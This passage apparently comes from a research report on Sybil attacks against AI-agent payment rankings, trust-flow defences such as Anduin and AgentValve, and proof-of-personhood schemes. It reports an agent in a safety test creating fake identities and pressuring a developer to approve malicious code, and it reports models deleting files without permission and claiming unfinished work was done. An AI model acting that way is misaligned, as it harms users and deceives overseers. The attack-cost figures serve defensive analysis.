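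Self-payment was cheap because the payer usually did not pay the transaction fee. In x402, a service called a facilitator submits the signed payment to the blockchain and covers the fee. Ling and colleagues estimated that all 136.7 million payments cost the facilitators about $356,000, while a second sampling method gave $143,000. Daily payments had their largest lasting fall when the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026. Some big groups of wallets shut down in the same weeks, so the data do not show how much of the fall the charge caused.

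As with the ERC-8004 reviewers, a shared funder does not prove a single owner. Ling and colleagues therefore call only the first row of the table fictitious and make no claim about anyone's intent. Even so, the number of wallets greatly overstates the number of independent buyers. The 112 most active wallets made half of all payments, but when wallets are grouped by operator, just three operators made half.

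Other filters also remove about half of the value. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study from the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million on three blockchains and removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, an article from the investment firm a16z crypto, cites an analyst whose filter reduced one month's volume on the blockchain from $3 million to $1.6 million. The public figure for that month was $24 million.

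Hodge then estimated that AI agents made only 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining payments by value, and that ordinary scripts made most of the rest. His test relies on varied prices, so it could miss an agent that keeps buying the same service.

### Rankings that count payments

Coinbase runs the x402 Bazaar, a catalogue of x402 services that agents can search and pay for. It is unrelated to the academic system Bazaar. According to Coinbase's *Discover services (Bazaar)*, the search results depend on how well a service matches the query, how complete its description is, its recent calls, and its number of different payers. If each fake payer cost 1.7 cents in fees, a seller could add a thousand of them for $17.

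Honest sellers also have reasons to pay themselves. According to Coinbase's *Get discovered (Bazaar)*, a service enters the catalogue only after someone has paid for it and drops out after 30 days without a payment. A seller with no customers can stay listed by buying from itself once a month. Separately from the search ranking, Coinbase hand-picks a group of featured services, which must be available at least 99% of the time.

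The catalogue also contains many duplicate entries. Ling and colleagues found that about 25,000 listings on Base led to only 811 payment addresses. Two sources generated 77% of the listings and earned about $2,234 between them. Coinbase limits how many results one web domain can fill, so a seller can take over a page of results only by spreading its listings over several domains.

One alternative is to weight each payment by the payer's reputation. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes TraceRank, which starts by giving some wallets a reputation based on outside evidence such as their trading record or social media activity. In the paper's example, a spam service has collected $1 from each of 10,000 new wallets, and a specialist service has collected $5,000 from 50 established buyers. The specialist service ranks higher because the new wallets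 have no reputation, so their payments add nothing to the spam service's score.

Shi and Joo report no test, and their formula has a weakness. Apart from any reputation a service starts with, its score is a fixed fraction of the average reputation of its payers, weighted by payment size and date. A spam service whose only customer is a reputable wallet that paid it a cent therefore scores as well as a service with a thousand such customers. An attacker can also lower a competitor's average by paying it from new wallets. If the 50 established buyers had each paid $100, then 333 payments of $1 from new wallets would halve the specialist service's score, because the formula gives large payments relatively little extra weight.

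### How Anduin finds sellers

Ramji and colleagues, at the payments company Circle, published Anduin in November 2026. They collected records of 66.1 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, from 23 March to 26 August 2026. The payments came from 162,882 buyers on 16 blockchains, and the median payment was one cent.

Anduin computes a separate set of ratings for each buyer. It starts with the sellers the buyer has paid, then finds co-users, meaning other buyers who have paid at least one of the same sellers. Any other seller a co-user has paid becomes a candidate. For example, if Ana has paid a translation service, and Ben has paid both that service and a map service, the map service becomes a candidate for Ana.

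Ramji and colleagues first considered three simple ratings:

- **Usage** counts how often buyers have used the seller. The attacker pays its own service from its own wallets, and each payment costs one fee.
- **Co-user count** is the number of co-users who have paid the seller. Online shops use a similar method, called collaborative filtering, to recommend what similar customers bought. Each of the attacker's wallets makes a tiny payment to the translation service, to become a co-user, and another to the attacker's own service.
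- **Co-user spending** adds up how much co-users have paid the seller. One Sybil wallet makes a tiny payment to the translation service and then an enormous one to the attacker's service. The attacker gets the enormous payment back.

All three fail because the attacker can raise the rating with payments to itself and at most a nominal payment to an honest seller.

### Three ratings based on flow

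In Anduin's own ratings, the capacity of each link is the amount paid. Trust flows from the buyer to a familiar seller, then to a co-user, then to the candidate. A co-user's large payment to the candidate therefore counts fully only if the earlier links can carry as much.

Suppose Ana has paid the translation service $4. Ben has paid $8 to the translation service and $8 to the map service, and Cleo has paid each of them $1. The three ratings give the map service different scores:

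1. **Maximum flow** gives it 4. Ben and Cleo could carry 9 between them, but everything has to pass through Ana's $4 link first.
2. **Summed flow** gives it 5. Each co-user gets a separate copy of Ana's link, so Ben carries 4 and Cleo carries 1.
3. **Amplified flow** gives it 8. The two copies of Ana's link form one shared link with a capacity of 8, and Ben can use all of it.

Maximum flow has the strictest limit, because no seller can score more than the buyer has spent in total. But this produced ties for 78% of the buyers in the test. The other two ratings distinguish candidates better because they give more credit when several co-users have paid the same seller.

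### Why extra wallets do not help

Ramji and colleagues proved that if an attacker pays honest sellers a total of m dollars, none of the three ratings can give the attacker's service a score above m, no matter how many wallets the attacker creates.

The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the sellers the buyer already pays, and that no honest co-user has paid the attacker's service. Every route to the service must then pass through one of the attacker's own wallets. Trust can reach those wallets only from the familiar sellers, over links the attacker created by paying those sellers. Cutting these links separates the buyer from the service, and their total capacity is at most m, so the flow to the service is at most m. Amplified flow enlarges only the buyer's own links, so it doesn't change the capacity of this cut.

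If honest co-users have paid the service, then by the same argument the limit is m plus the amount they paid. An established service with real customers can therefore reach a high rating for less money than an unknown one. This is reasonable when the customers were satisfied, but payment records don't include complaints, so a buyer who paid for a useless answer still counts as a supporter.

The assumption about familiar sellers matters more. Suppose Ana has spent $10 at a weather service that the attacker owns. The attacker can send $10 from each of 1,000 wallets to the weather service and $10 more from each to a new service, recovering the money each time. Summed and amplified flow would both give the new service a rating of 10,000, and the attacker would pay about $34 in fees, at 1.7 cents per payment. Maximum flow would give it 10, the amount Ana paid. The ratings that best predict buyers'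 choices therefore fail worst once an attacker has made one real sale to the buyer.

### Accuracy and attack cost

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on payments from the 90 days to 21 June 2026. For each test buyer, they checked whether the top-ranked seller was the first new seller the buyer paid in the next 30 days. The average buyer had 381 candidate sellers, so a random choice would have been right about 0.3% of the time.

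They then added an attacker's service to the records and calculated the least the attacker would have to spend for the service to reach a given rank for every test buyer. The flow ratings in the table weight each link by dollars paid plus fees.

| Rating | Correct first choice | First place, all 813 buyers | Top 25, all 813 buyers | First place, largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 | – |
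| Co-user spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 | – |
| Co-user count | 23.2% | $358 | $50 | $1.86 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 | $289 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 | $289 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 | $291 |

Anduin's main achievement is that amplified flow predicts buyers' choices about as well as the co-user count but makes taking first place 23 times as expensive for an attacker. Reaching the top 25 is only 11 times as expensive as it is under the co-user count.

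The high cost of first place under the usage rating is misleading. It comes from 12.8 million fees, but the records contain only 136,646 buyers, so the calculation must count payments, while the paper's definition counts different buyers. Under that definition, even a seller that every buyer had paid could be overtaken for about $2,300.

The test buyers had spent $41,331 in total, and taking first place for all of them under amplified flow costs 20% of that. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and taking first place for that buyer alone costs 2.3% of that amount, so the attacker would profit if first place brought in revenue equal to 3% of it. Taking first place for the 79 largest buyers, who made 91% of the spending, costs $5,490.

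Each payment an attacker makes to an honest seller also buys a real service. If the attacker can use or resell the data it bought, the attack costs less than the table shows. A company that already buys from popular sellers for its ordinary business could improve its own service's rating for little more than fees.

The cost estimates also assume that the attacker pays every transaction fee, but facilitators often pay these fees. Link weights include fees, so when a facilitator pays the fee, a payment of a tenth of a cent would count as 1.8 cents, 18 times what the attacker spent. Weighting links by payment amount alone would fix this with almost no loss of accuracy, since amplified flow still ranked the right seller first for 22.5% of buyers.

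A logarithmic weight raised the figure to 23.6%, the best result for amplified flow in the main comparison, but it would probably make attacks cheaper. An honest customer's $1,000 has a weight of 6.9, which an attacker can match by paying 10 cents from each of 73 wallets, or $7.30 before fees. Ramji and colleagues did not calculate attack costs for this version.

Counting the days on which a buyer paid a seller worked better still, with 25.5% correct. This reduces the effect of a sudden burst of payments, and an attacker has to keep paying for weeks to imitate a long relationship. That delay is hard to express in dollars, so the main cost comparison leaves it out.

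### Who the test leaves out

Of the 136,646 buyers in the records, only 3,656 paid anyone in the 30 days after the cut-off date, and 813 (0.6% of all buyers) paid an established seller that was new to them. The test had to use these 813 because the others made no new choice to predict. They may be unusually active, though, and the results provide little evidence about buyers who use one service once.

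Some of the 813 may also be fake. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from an address to itself, but they describe no step that removes groups of wallets with the same funder. Such groups made most of the x402 payments on Base. If one script controlled several test buyers, their next purchases would be easy to predict from each other's records, and the ratings would look more accurate than they are for independent customers.

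A new buyer sees no ratings because Anduin has no past payment to start from. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a curated list. New sellers also stay unrated until a co-user buys from them. An attacker can get its own service rated by buying from popular sellers through a second wallet, and an honest new seller could do the same. If this became common, newcomers would in effect pay established sellers to be found.

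The accuracy measure shows whom buyers paid next, not whether they got good service. A badly run service with a monopoly could be easy to predict and rank first. Anduin could help an agent find a service that similar buyers use, but a high rating is weak evidence that the service is safe or reliable.

Circle has a commercial interest in this work. It issues USDC, the digital dollar used for 99.6% of x402 payments by value, according to Hodge. Circle's *Agent Marketplace* describes the company's catalogue of x402 services that accept USDC, and The Paypers' *Circle launches agent discovery layer for USDC payments* reports that agents can search it automatically. Good ratings based on payments would make both products more useful. Other researchers can check most of the results against public payment records, and the validity of the proofs does not depend on who wrote them.

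### AgentValve: limiting losses

Anduin advises a buyer on whom to pay, but does not limit what the buyer can lose if the advice is wrong. Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve in October 2026 to limit those losses. It uses the capacities in a trust graph to decide whether a payment may go ahead, and does not rank sellers.

A payment of $5 works as follows:

1. The buyer's software looks for paths to the seller that together have $5 of free capacity.
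2. A smart contract checks the paths, sends the seller the money and reserves $5 of capacity along the route. No other payment can use that capacity in the meantime.
3. The buyer reports how the purchase went. A good report frees the reserved capacity and adds $5 to the buyer's direct link to the seller. A neutral report, or none before the deadline, frees the capacity without adding any. A bad report removes the reserved capacity permanently.

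The seller keeps the money even after a bad report, so AgentValve limits fraud but doesn't compensate victims. The reservations stop buyers from relying on the same capacity at once, so at any moment honest agents can lose no more to an attacker than the total capacity of their links to the attacker's identities.

A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee of W dollars to get a first link worth W dollars from a TrustRoot, one of the agents assumed to be honest, if the root still has budget for newcomers. Splitting the fee among many identities does not buy more capacity, so an attacker who pays $100 to enter under 100 names can steal at most $100 through these first links and would at best break even. A new buyer can make a first purchase through a TrustRoot without any links, which avoids Anduin's problem with new buyers.

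Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks with up to 10,000 Sybil identities. Under two simpler policies, based on the total number or value of good reports, an attacker with 10,000 identities received 10,000 times as much as an attacker with one. Under AgentValve, the amount did not change with the number of identities. The simulation confirms that the software does what the theorem requires, but the 10,000-fold difference is artificial, because the researchers set up the simpler policies so that each extra identity added the same amount.

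The limit applies at any one moment, but losses over time can exceed it. A seller can provide good service on $500 of sales, collect $500 of new trust from its customers, and then start cheating. If the customers don't notice before the reporting deadline, the reserved capacity becomes free again and the seller can cheat them repeatedly. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice fraud but also ties up trust that other payments could use.

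### Attacks on the trust supply

Because bad reports destroy trust, an attacker can also do damage as a buyer by routing payments through honest agents and then complaining about every purchase, even when the service was good. Each complaint removes capacity that honest agents need for their own payments.

Zhang and colleagues limit this depletion attack by making attackers earn access to the honest part of the graph. Apart from the special first purchases, an attacker's route needs a link from one of its identities to an honest agent. It gets such a link only by paying an honest seller and giving a good report, and complaints use up this link as well. If a path may have at most H links, at least one must lead into the honest part, so at most H − 1 can join honest agents. It follows that

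honest capacity destroyed ≤ (H − 1) × attacker's payments to honest agents

With H = 6, an attacker that has paid honest sellers $100 can destroy at most $500 of capacity. The damage reached this limit in an artificial network built as the worst case. It was usually smaller in a network based on real Ethereum payments, averaging 3.6 times the attacker's payments with H = 8, against a limit of 7 times.

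As in Anduin, the attacker loses less than it pays, because it receives services in return and a seller may refund a payment without removing the trust that payment created. An attacker can also block capacity without complaining, by leaving payments unreported until the deadline and then making new ones. Zhang and colleagues leave a defence against this to future work.

### Refused payments and fees

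Short paths limit the damage from complaints but make AgentValve refuse more honest payments. The network based on Ethereum payments had 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. With paths of at most 6 links and at most 4 paths per payment, AgentValve accepted 41% of 100 test payments. Allowing up to 10 links and 8 paths raised this to 50%. Another 44% would have failed under any limits because the network lacked enough capacity between the buyer and the seller.

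AgentValve accepted nearly all payments in artificial networks with six links per agent when it could split a payment across several paths. Zhang and colleagues expect real markets to become denser as they grow. If markets remain divided into separate groups, like the x402 buyers clustered around single sellers, many payments between honest strangers will still fail.

The other obstacle is cost. Approving a payment over a single direct link costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, or 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment of one cent in Anduin's data. Longer routes cost more, and recording the buyer's report adds another fee.

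At the Base fee level Ling and colleagues sampled in June 2026, the same approval would cost about 0.4 cents, which is still 40% of a one-cent purchase. Even the highest Ethereum figure adds only 0.4% to a $50 purchase. AgentValve is therefore better suited to larger payments, or to buying a thousand calls to a service at once, than to checking each call separately.

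## Proof of personhood, identity checks and deposits

Anduin and AgentValve let anyone create wallets and try to make the extra ones useless. A site can instead make identities scarce. The strictest way is proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a distinct human, ideally with only one account per person. *Proof-of-Personhood* (Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for cryptocurrencies, where influence otherwise depends on computing power or wealth.

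A short online note, *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, suggests judging such schemes by how much each additional identity costs one person. Ideally, the first identity would be free and the second infinitely expensive.

Sign-up forms no longer keep software out. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that in a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake online identities and tried to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

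The table compares the main ways to make identities scarce.

| Method | What the person does | Who has to be honest | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone check | Enters a code from a text message | Phone companies | A number that can link accounts on different sites |
| Government ID | Shows a document or digital ID | The state and the company checking it | Often a name and photo |
| Iris scan (World ID) | Lets a device photograph face and eyes | The company and its devices | Images to the device, but only a proof to the site |
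| Vouching (BrightID) | Gets existing members to confirm a connection | Existing members | Who knows whom |
| Scheduled test (Idena) | Solves puzzles at the same time as everyone else | Most other participants | Little beyond the account's record |
| Combined score (Human Passport) | Collects several other checks | Every service behind those checks | Which accounts the person has linked |
| Deposit | Locks up money | Whoever decides when to seize it | Usually a wallet and its payments |

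### Phone checks and the price of a fake account

Most platforms verify new accounts with a code sent by text message. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a Cambridge study, tracked the daily price of a code across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

In the year to July 2025, a phone verification code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. The average was 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the UK and 8 cents in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. An attacker who needed 450 accounts to rig Arena's ranking would pay $117 for codes at the US price. The attacker could pay less if the site accepted numbers from cheaper countries.

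Codes do not always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference comes from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms recognise and block. If buyers also pay for failed attempts, a 21% success rate means paying for almost five attempts, on average, to get one working account.

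Attackers can also buy ready-made accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language shop that sells Gmail accounts from about $1.37 and offers some that are three months old. Where such shops exist, attackers can meet a site's one-month age requirement without waiting by paying a little more for an older account.

The cost of an attack can be lower than these prices suggest, because one phone number may verify several accounts on the same site. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, give the cost of g accounts as

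K × ⌈g/m⌉ + c × g

where K is the price of a number, m is how many accounts it can verify, and c covers the other costs of each account. Suppose a number costs $1 and verifies five accounts, and the other costs are 10 cents per account. A hundred accounts then cost $30, while a designer who assumes one number per account would expect $110. Using published prices, Maleki and colleagues found that such estimates are 1.6 to 4.3 times too high.

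Raising the price of phone numbers can therefore hurt honest people most. In this example, a $1 increase adds $1 to the cost of an honest visitor's only account but 20 cents to the cost of each of the attacker's. Maleki and colleagues show that a strict limit on accounts per number removes this difference in cost per account without raising the price for someone with one account.

However, a site's own limit does not stop vendors from using the same SIM card on hundreds of other platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost by selling codes for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, and can then supply a code for a small AI leaderboard at almost no extra cost.

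### Government ID

Many sites that check government ID ask for a photo of the document and a selfie. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI can fake the selfie and that fraudsters can buy pictures of real people holding their passports. Sites that use these checks also collect names and photos that they don't need for counting voters.

A digital identity wallet could avoid both problems. European Union law requires every member state to offer one by December 2026, free for individuals. The wallet holds state-issued identification data, which must be unique to each person within that state. A person could use it to prove they hold such data without showing their name. However, a site that requests this proof directly from the wallet must register with the authorities and may be able to recognise the same credential later.

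### World ID and the market for verified people

World, formerly Worldcoin, was co-founded by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and scans people's irises to check that each person enrols only once. A device called the Orb photographs the person's face and eyes and turns the images into an iris code. It checks that nobody has enrolled with that iris before, then encrypts the images and sends them to the person's phone, according to the company's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. Websites receive a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the person has enrolled but doesn't reveal who they are.

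World says it has verified about 18 million people. A World ID can be based on an iris scan, a selfie or a government ID, and each service decides which level to require (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). A leaderboard that accepted selfies would get much weaker protection than one that required iris scans.

People can sell a credential based on an iris scan, even though an iris is hard to copy. In 2023, people in China reportedly paid residents of Cambodia, Kenya and other countries as little as $30 for an iris scan, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*. Worldcoin replied that the main problem was people selling World IDs they had already verified.

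*Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reported that the investigator ZachXBT raised the issue again in April 2026. According to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*, ZachXBT shared a screenshot of verified accounts on sale from 50 cents each. That is about half the average price of a WhatsApp verification code in the Cambridge data. The advertisement is weak evidence of the real price because it does not prove that the accounts work.

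World's app can also make a World ID harder to sell by comparing a live selfie with the Orb's photograph, which stays on the owner's phone. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes World's product for Zoom calls, which also compares both images with the video. A buyer would need the seller's cooperation at every check. But a check on Zoom remains valid for 24 hours by default, so on a site with a similar rule, an attacker could pay someone to take one selfie a day.

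### Vouching

BrightID accepts people based on their connections to existing members, without requiring documents or biometrics. The theorems about trust graphs apply to BrightID too, so the number of fake identities depends on how many honest members an attacker can persuade to connect with those identities.

Vouching for a friend is easier than knowing that the friend has only one identity. Someone could ask colleagues to confirm one account and a sports club to confirm another, without either group lying. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) describes the underlying question as "Who verifies the verifier?"

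Newcomers also need to know a member. Ğ1, a currency whose members vouch for each other, had only 2,590 members in April 2020, according to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025). A leaderboard that accepted votes only from members of such a network would lose almost all its voters.

### How Idena's real humans became puppets

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, tests all its participants at the same moment every one to three weeks. They have two minutes to solve six puzzles, each by choosing the order of pictures that tells a sensible story. As in Douceur's simultaneous tests, the shared timing limits how many accounts one person can keep.

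*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) studied the system up to May 2022. It found that bots had failed to create accounts, and estimated from anecdotal evidence that a very quick person could pass as two people, or very rarely three. Newer AI models may be able to solve the puzzles.

Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each participant's earnings, and an account lost its verified status if its owner withdrew that money. A seller could take the payment, withdraw the locked money and leave the buyer with an unverified account.

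Attackers instead recruited people to take the tests and hand over their accounts' secret keys. Ohlhaver and colleagues call these operators puppeteers. A participant could earn about $2 to $14 for a half-hour session, but puppeteers passed on at most part of this. Twenty-three operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts by May 2022 and received almost half of the rewards.

Idena is probably the best evidence on the limits of proof of personhood. Its test worked as designed, and nearly every account had a real person behind it, yet a few operators controlled much of the network. Nikulin, who reported this, founded Idena, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

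Idena's rewards paid for the puppets, but an attacker on a leaderboard that doesn't pay voters would have to cover the whole cost. At $2 to $14 each, 450 people would cost $900 to $6,300 per session, which is far more than the same number of phone codes but still a small sum for an AI company.

### Combined scores

Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, gives people points for several different checks, and each site sets the score it requires. Gitcoin, which raises money for open-source software, needed protection because its funding method strongly rewards a large number of donors. Under this method, called quadratic funding, a project's share of the matching money depends on

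(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one donor's contribution. A single donation of $100 gives 100. The same $100 from 100 accounts, each giving $1, gives 10,000. Token giveaways that pay a fixed amount per wallet create a similar temptation.

When a site adds up points from several checks, a fake identity costs as much as the cheapest set of checks that reaches the required total. Suppose a site requires 20 points and gives 10 for a phone number, 10 for a Gmail account and 20 for an iris scan. At the prices above, an attacker can pay $1.63 for the first two and skip the iris scan. Accepting more kinds of evidence helps honest people who lack one of them, but it also gives attackers more ways to reach the total.

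### The design of personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential. An issuer, such as a government or a company, gives each person at most one. The person can use it on many sites, and neither the sites nor the issuer can trace the person, even by pooling their records.

A simplified version works as follows:

1. The person proves to the issuer, through a process with an offline element such as a visit or a physical document, that they are real and have not enrolled before.
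2. The person's phone stores a secret that belongs to the credential.
3. When the person signs up to a site, the phone computes a pseudonym from the secret and the site's name, and proves that the secret belongs to a valid credential without revealing which one.

The calculation always gives the same pseudonym on the same site, so the site could recognise a second account as a duplicate. On another site, it gives an unrelated pseudonym. A leaderboard could limit each person to 100 votes a day, or ban someone permanently, without learning their name. Credentials expire or require periodic rechecks, which makes a stolen or sold one harder to use.

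*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a version based on the European wallet. A person shows the wallet to one issuer, which signs a fixed number of tokens without seeing them. The person then spends a token to open a session on a website. If an honest issuer gives each person k tokens per period, nobody can appear as more than k visitors on one site in that period.

Current wallets do not support this limit. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and users can delete that pseudonym and create another. One person could therefore collect k tokens repeatedly, and Porcelli acknowledges that the guarantee will not hold until a better wallet is available.

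Neither design can detect whether credential holders make their own choices. Holders can rent out their votes or let a program cast them. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that World ID's guarantees hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share credentials and software cannot generate them. But a limit per person still forces an attacker to recruit more people to get more votes.

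### Exclusion, coercion and the power of issuers

Any such credential excludes some honest people, who may lack documents or a suitable phone, distrust the issuer, or live where it does not operate. A leaderboard that accepted only European wallets would measure the preferences of Europeans alone. Adler and colleagues list equal access among the main problems to solve. They also list free expression, because people may stay silent if they doubt that a credential hides their identity.

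Consent is another difficulty. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin companies to delete biometric data after finding that they had obtained consent by offering tokens. The Philippine privacy regulator reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and ordered the project to stop. Hong Kong's regulator had ordered the project to stop scanning there in 2024 because it found the collection of face and iris images excessive.

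World now offers to install Orbs in employers' offices. Workers may find it hard to refuse a scan if their employer expects one. An employer or government could also order people to vote a certain way, and each vote would still come from a distinct person.

The issuer has power over everyone who depends on it. In Porcelli's design, a state that runs an issuer can see who enrolled but not which sites they visit. It can also stop a person from getting new tokens by revoking their identification data. A dishonest issuer could give tokens to machines, and every site that trusted the issuer would admit those machines until the site removed the issuer from its list.

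Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single one can shut people out, but a person can then get one credential from each. With five issuers, an attacker who needs 450 identities has to recruit 90 people instead of 450. A leaderboard could probably accept that, because recruiting 90 people is still much harder than buying 450 phone codes.

Employees of OpenAI and Microsoft are among the proposal's main authors. The proposal does not endorse a particular system, and it says that a credential need not use biometrics.

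### Why one credential per person does not fit agents

A limit of one account per person makes sense for Arena's voters, but one person may have good reasons to run many AI agents. A registry that allowed each person only one agent would exclude honest businesses, but if it set no limit, a credential would not stop someone from filling the list with copies.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) makes the more basic objection that proof of personhood relies on a human body or a person's social ties, whereas an agent has no body and its owner can easily copy it. It suggests that an agent's uniqueness could instead rest on a fingerprint of the model, a statement from the operator or a deposit. A fingerprint seems the least promising of these for ranking agents, since thousands of independent businesses may use the same model.

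A better approach is to count owners instead of agents. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes World's AgentKit, which lets a verified person authorise agents to use their World ID. One person can authorise several agents, and a site can set a shared limit for all of them. BlockEden.xyz (2026) gives the example of five free trials per human.

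*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, discusses giving each human one root credential, binding every agent to a responsible party, and disregarding endorsements that come from one party's agents. If a registry applied these rules to ratings, the 80 rating addresses that one operator funded on Base would count as one reviewer unless the operator recruited more people.

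Counting owners could also prevent whitewashing. The owner of a badly rated agent would have the same pseudonym when registering a new one, so the registry could carry the bad record over. But competitors could then see which agents belong together, and some honest businesses would want to keep that private.

None of these measures shows whether an agent is any good. Fraudsters and incompetent developers can pass an iris scan as easily as anyone else. A registry can reasonably use proof of a human owner to decide whose ratings count, but it should not rank an agent higher because its owner has that proof.

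### Binding agents to accountable owners

An anonymous credential can show that ten agents share an owner, but it doesn't identify anyone a cheated customer could sue. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have to take responsibility for what agents do, because people create them and assign their tasks.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes an identity system that separates agents from their human principals, limits how long an agent's authority lasts, and holds the principals liable. The system is meant to stop operators from using swarms of cloned agents to escape a bad reputation while denying responsibility.

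*Binding Agent ID* (2025) also ties an agent to its code. The operator passes a biometric check, a blockchain stores the agent's identity, and a cryptographic proof shows that the agent is running the registered program. This could reveal when an owner replaces a well-reviewed agent with a different program, which the ERC-8004 registries cannot detect. But if the program calls a model on another company's server, proof of the program's code may not show which model answered.

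Company ownership complicates all these schemes. Businesses run many agents, and European law provides separate identification data for companies. One person can own twenty companies, so a registry that treated each company as a separate owner would let that person mount a Sybil attack for the price of registering them. To prevent this, the registry would have to find out who controls each company.

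### Deposits and rich attackers

In a deposit system, participants lock up some money instead of proving who they are. They lose it if they break the rules, a penalty blockchain developers call slashing. Unlike a fee, the deposit costs an honest participant little, because they eventually get it back.

An attacker also gets the money back unless someone catches them. For n identities with a deposit of D each, the expected cost is roughly

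n × D × (r × t + q)

where r is the yearly interest rate, t is the time in years and q is the chance of losing the deposit. Suppose 450 accounts each lock up $100 for a month, at 5% interest. The attacker needs $45,000 but loses only about $190 in interest. If there is also a 10% chance of losing each deposit, the expected cost rises by $4,500. Most of the deterrent therefore comes from the chance of getting caught, which is low when fake voters behave like real ones.

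A large AI company can easily lock up $45,000 for a month, while many casual visitors would refuse to pay even $10 before voting. Friedman and Resnick found the same problem with entry fees.

A system can make Sybil identities pointless by giving each participant influence in proportion to their deposit. Someone who splits $1,000 among ten identities gains no influence, but the richest participants have the most. Ethereum works this way and requires people who take part on their own to lock up 32 ETH, worth more than $64,000 in October 2024. Those with less can join a pool. *Proof-of-Personhood Blockchain* (Robinson, 2024) reports that one pool, Lido, held 28.1% of all deposits. A malicious group with a third of the deposits could disrupt the network.

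Seizing a deposit fairly also requires evidence. Ethereum can punish a participant who signs two contradictory statements, because anyone can check the signatures. A leaderboard has no comparable proof that a vote is dishonest, because honest people disagree about which answer is better. If it seized the deposits of voters who often disagreed with the majority, honest voters would learn to follow the majority.

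Deposits work better for agents that sell services, because a customer can sometimes prove that an agent failed to deliver. The seized money could compensate the customer, which AgentValve does not do. But if customers receive the deposit, some will file false complaints to get it, so somebody has to judge disputes.

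## Public rankings of AI safety

Fake identities can distort a safety ranking only if outsiders supply some of its data. Arena's Alignment Index scores AI models on their work for real users. Gray Swan, a security company, writes and runs its own tests for its Frontier Hazard Tracker. It also holds public red-teaming contests, in which people compete to make models break their rules. The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades models on their answers to dangerous prompts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index.

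| Ranking | Main input | Who can add to it | Who pays | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Index | Sessions with real users | Anyone who uses Arena's agents | Investors, and companies that buy evaluations | The scores, but not by rerunning the sessions |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Private tests | Staff, and contestants whose attacks the staff reuse | A company that sells testing and security to AI developers | The data behind the charts, but not the questions |
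| Red-teaming contests | Attacks by the public | Anyone who enters | The organiser, which also pays prizes | The success rates |
| AILuminate | Hidden prompts | MLCommons and its contractors | Mainly the consortium's members | The method and practice prompts |
| AI Safety Index | Experts' grades | Invited experts, and companies through a questionnaire | Donors | The grades and most of the evidence |

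### What the Alignment Index measures

Arena introduced the index on 8 October 2026, with results for 27 models from 90,000 sessions in which people used agents for their own work. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the index covers three kinds of failure: doing something the user did not ask for, attributing a statement or fact to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished work that has not been done, which Arena calls deceptive completion. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never made. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the first results. Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth.

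Arena lists the index among its agent leaderboards, which use sessions from its Agent Mode. A user gives an agent a whole job, such as building a website, and every run counts toward the agent leaderboard, according to Product Hunt's *Agent Mode on Arena*. Arena described the general method in June. Its software picks a model at random for each session, so that no model gets easier users than another except by chance. For each measure of success, it then estimates

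effect of a model = average result with that model − average result across an even mix of models

Recent sessions have more weight, so a burst of false ones would have its largest effect straight away.

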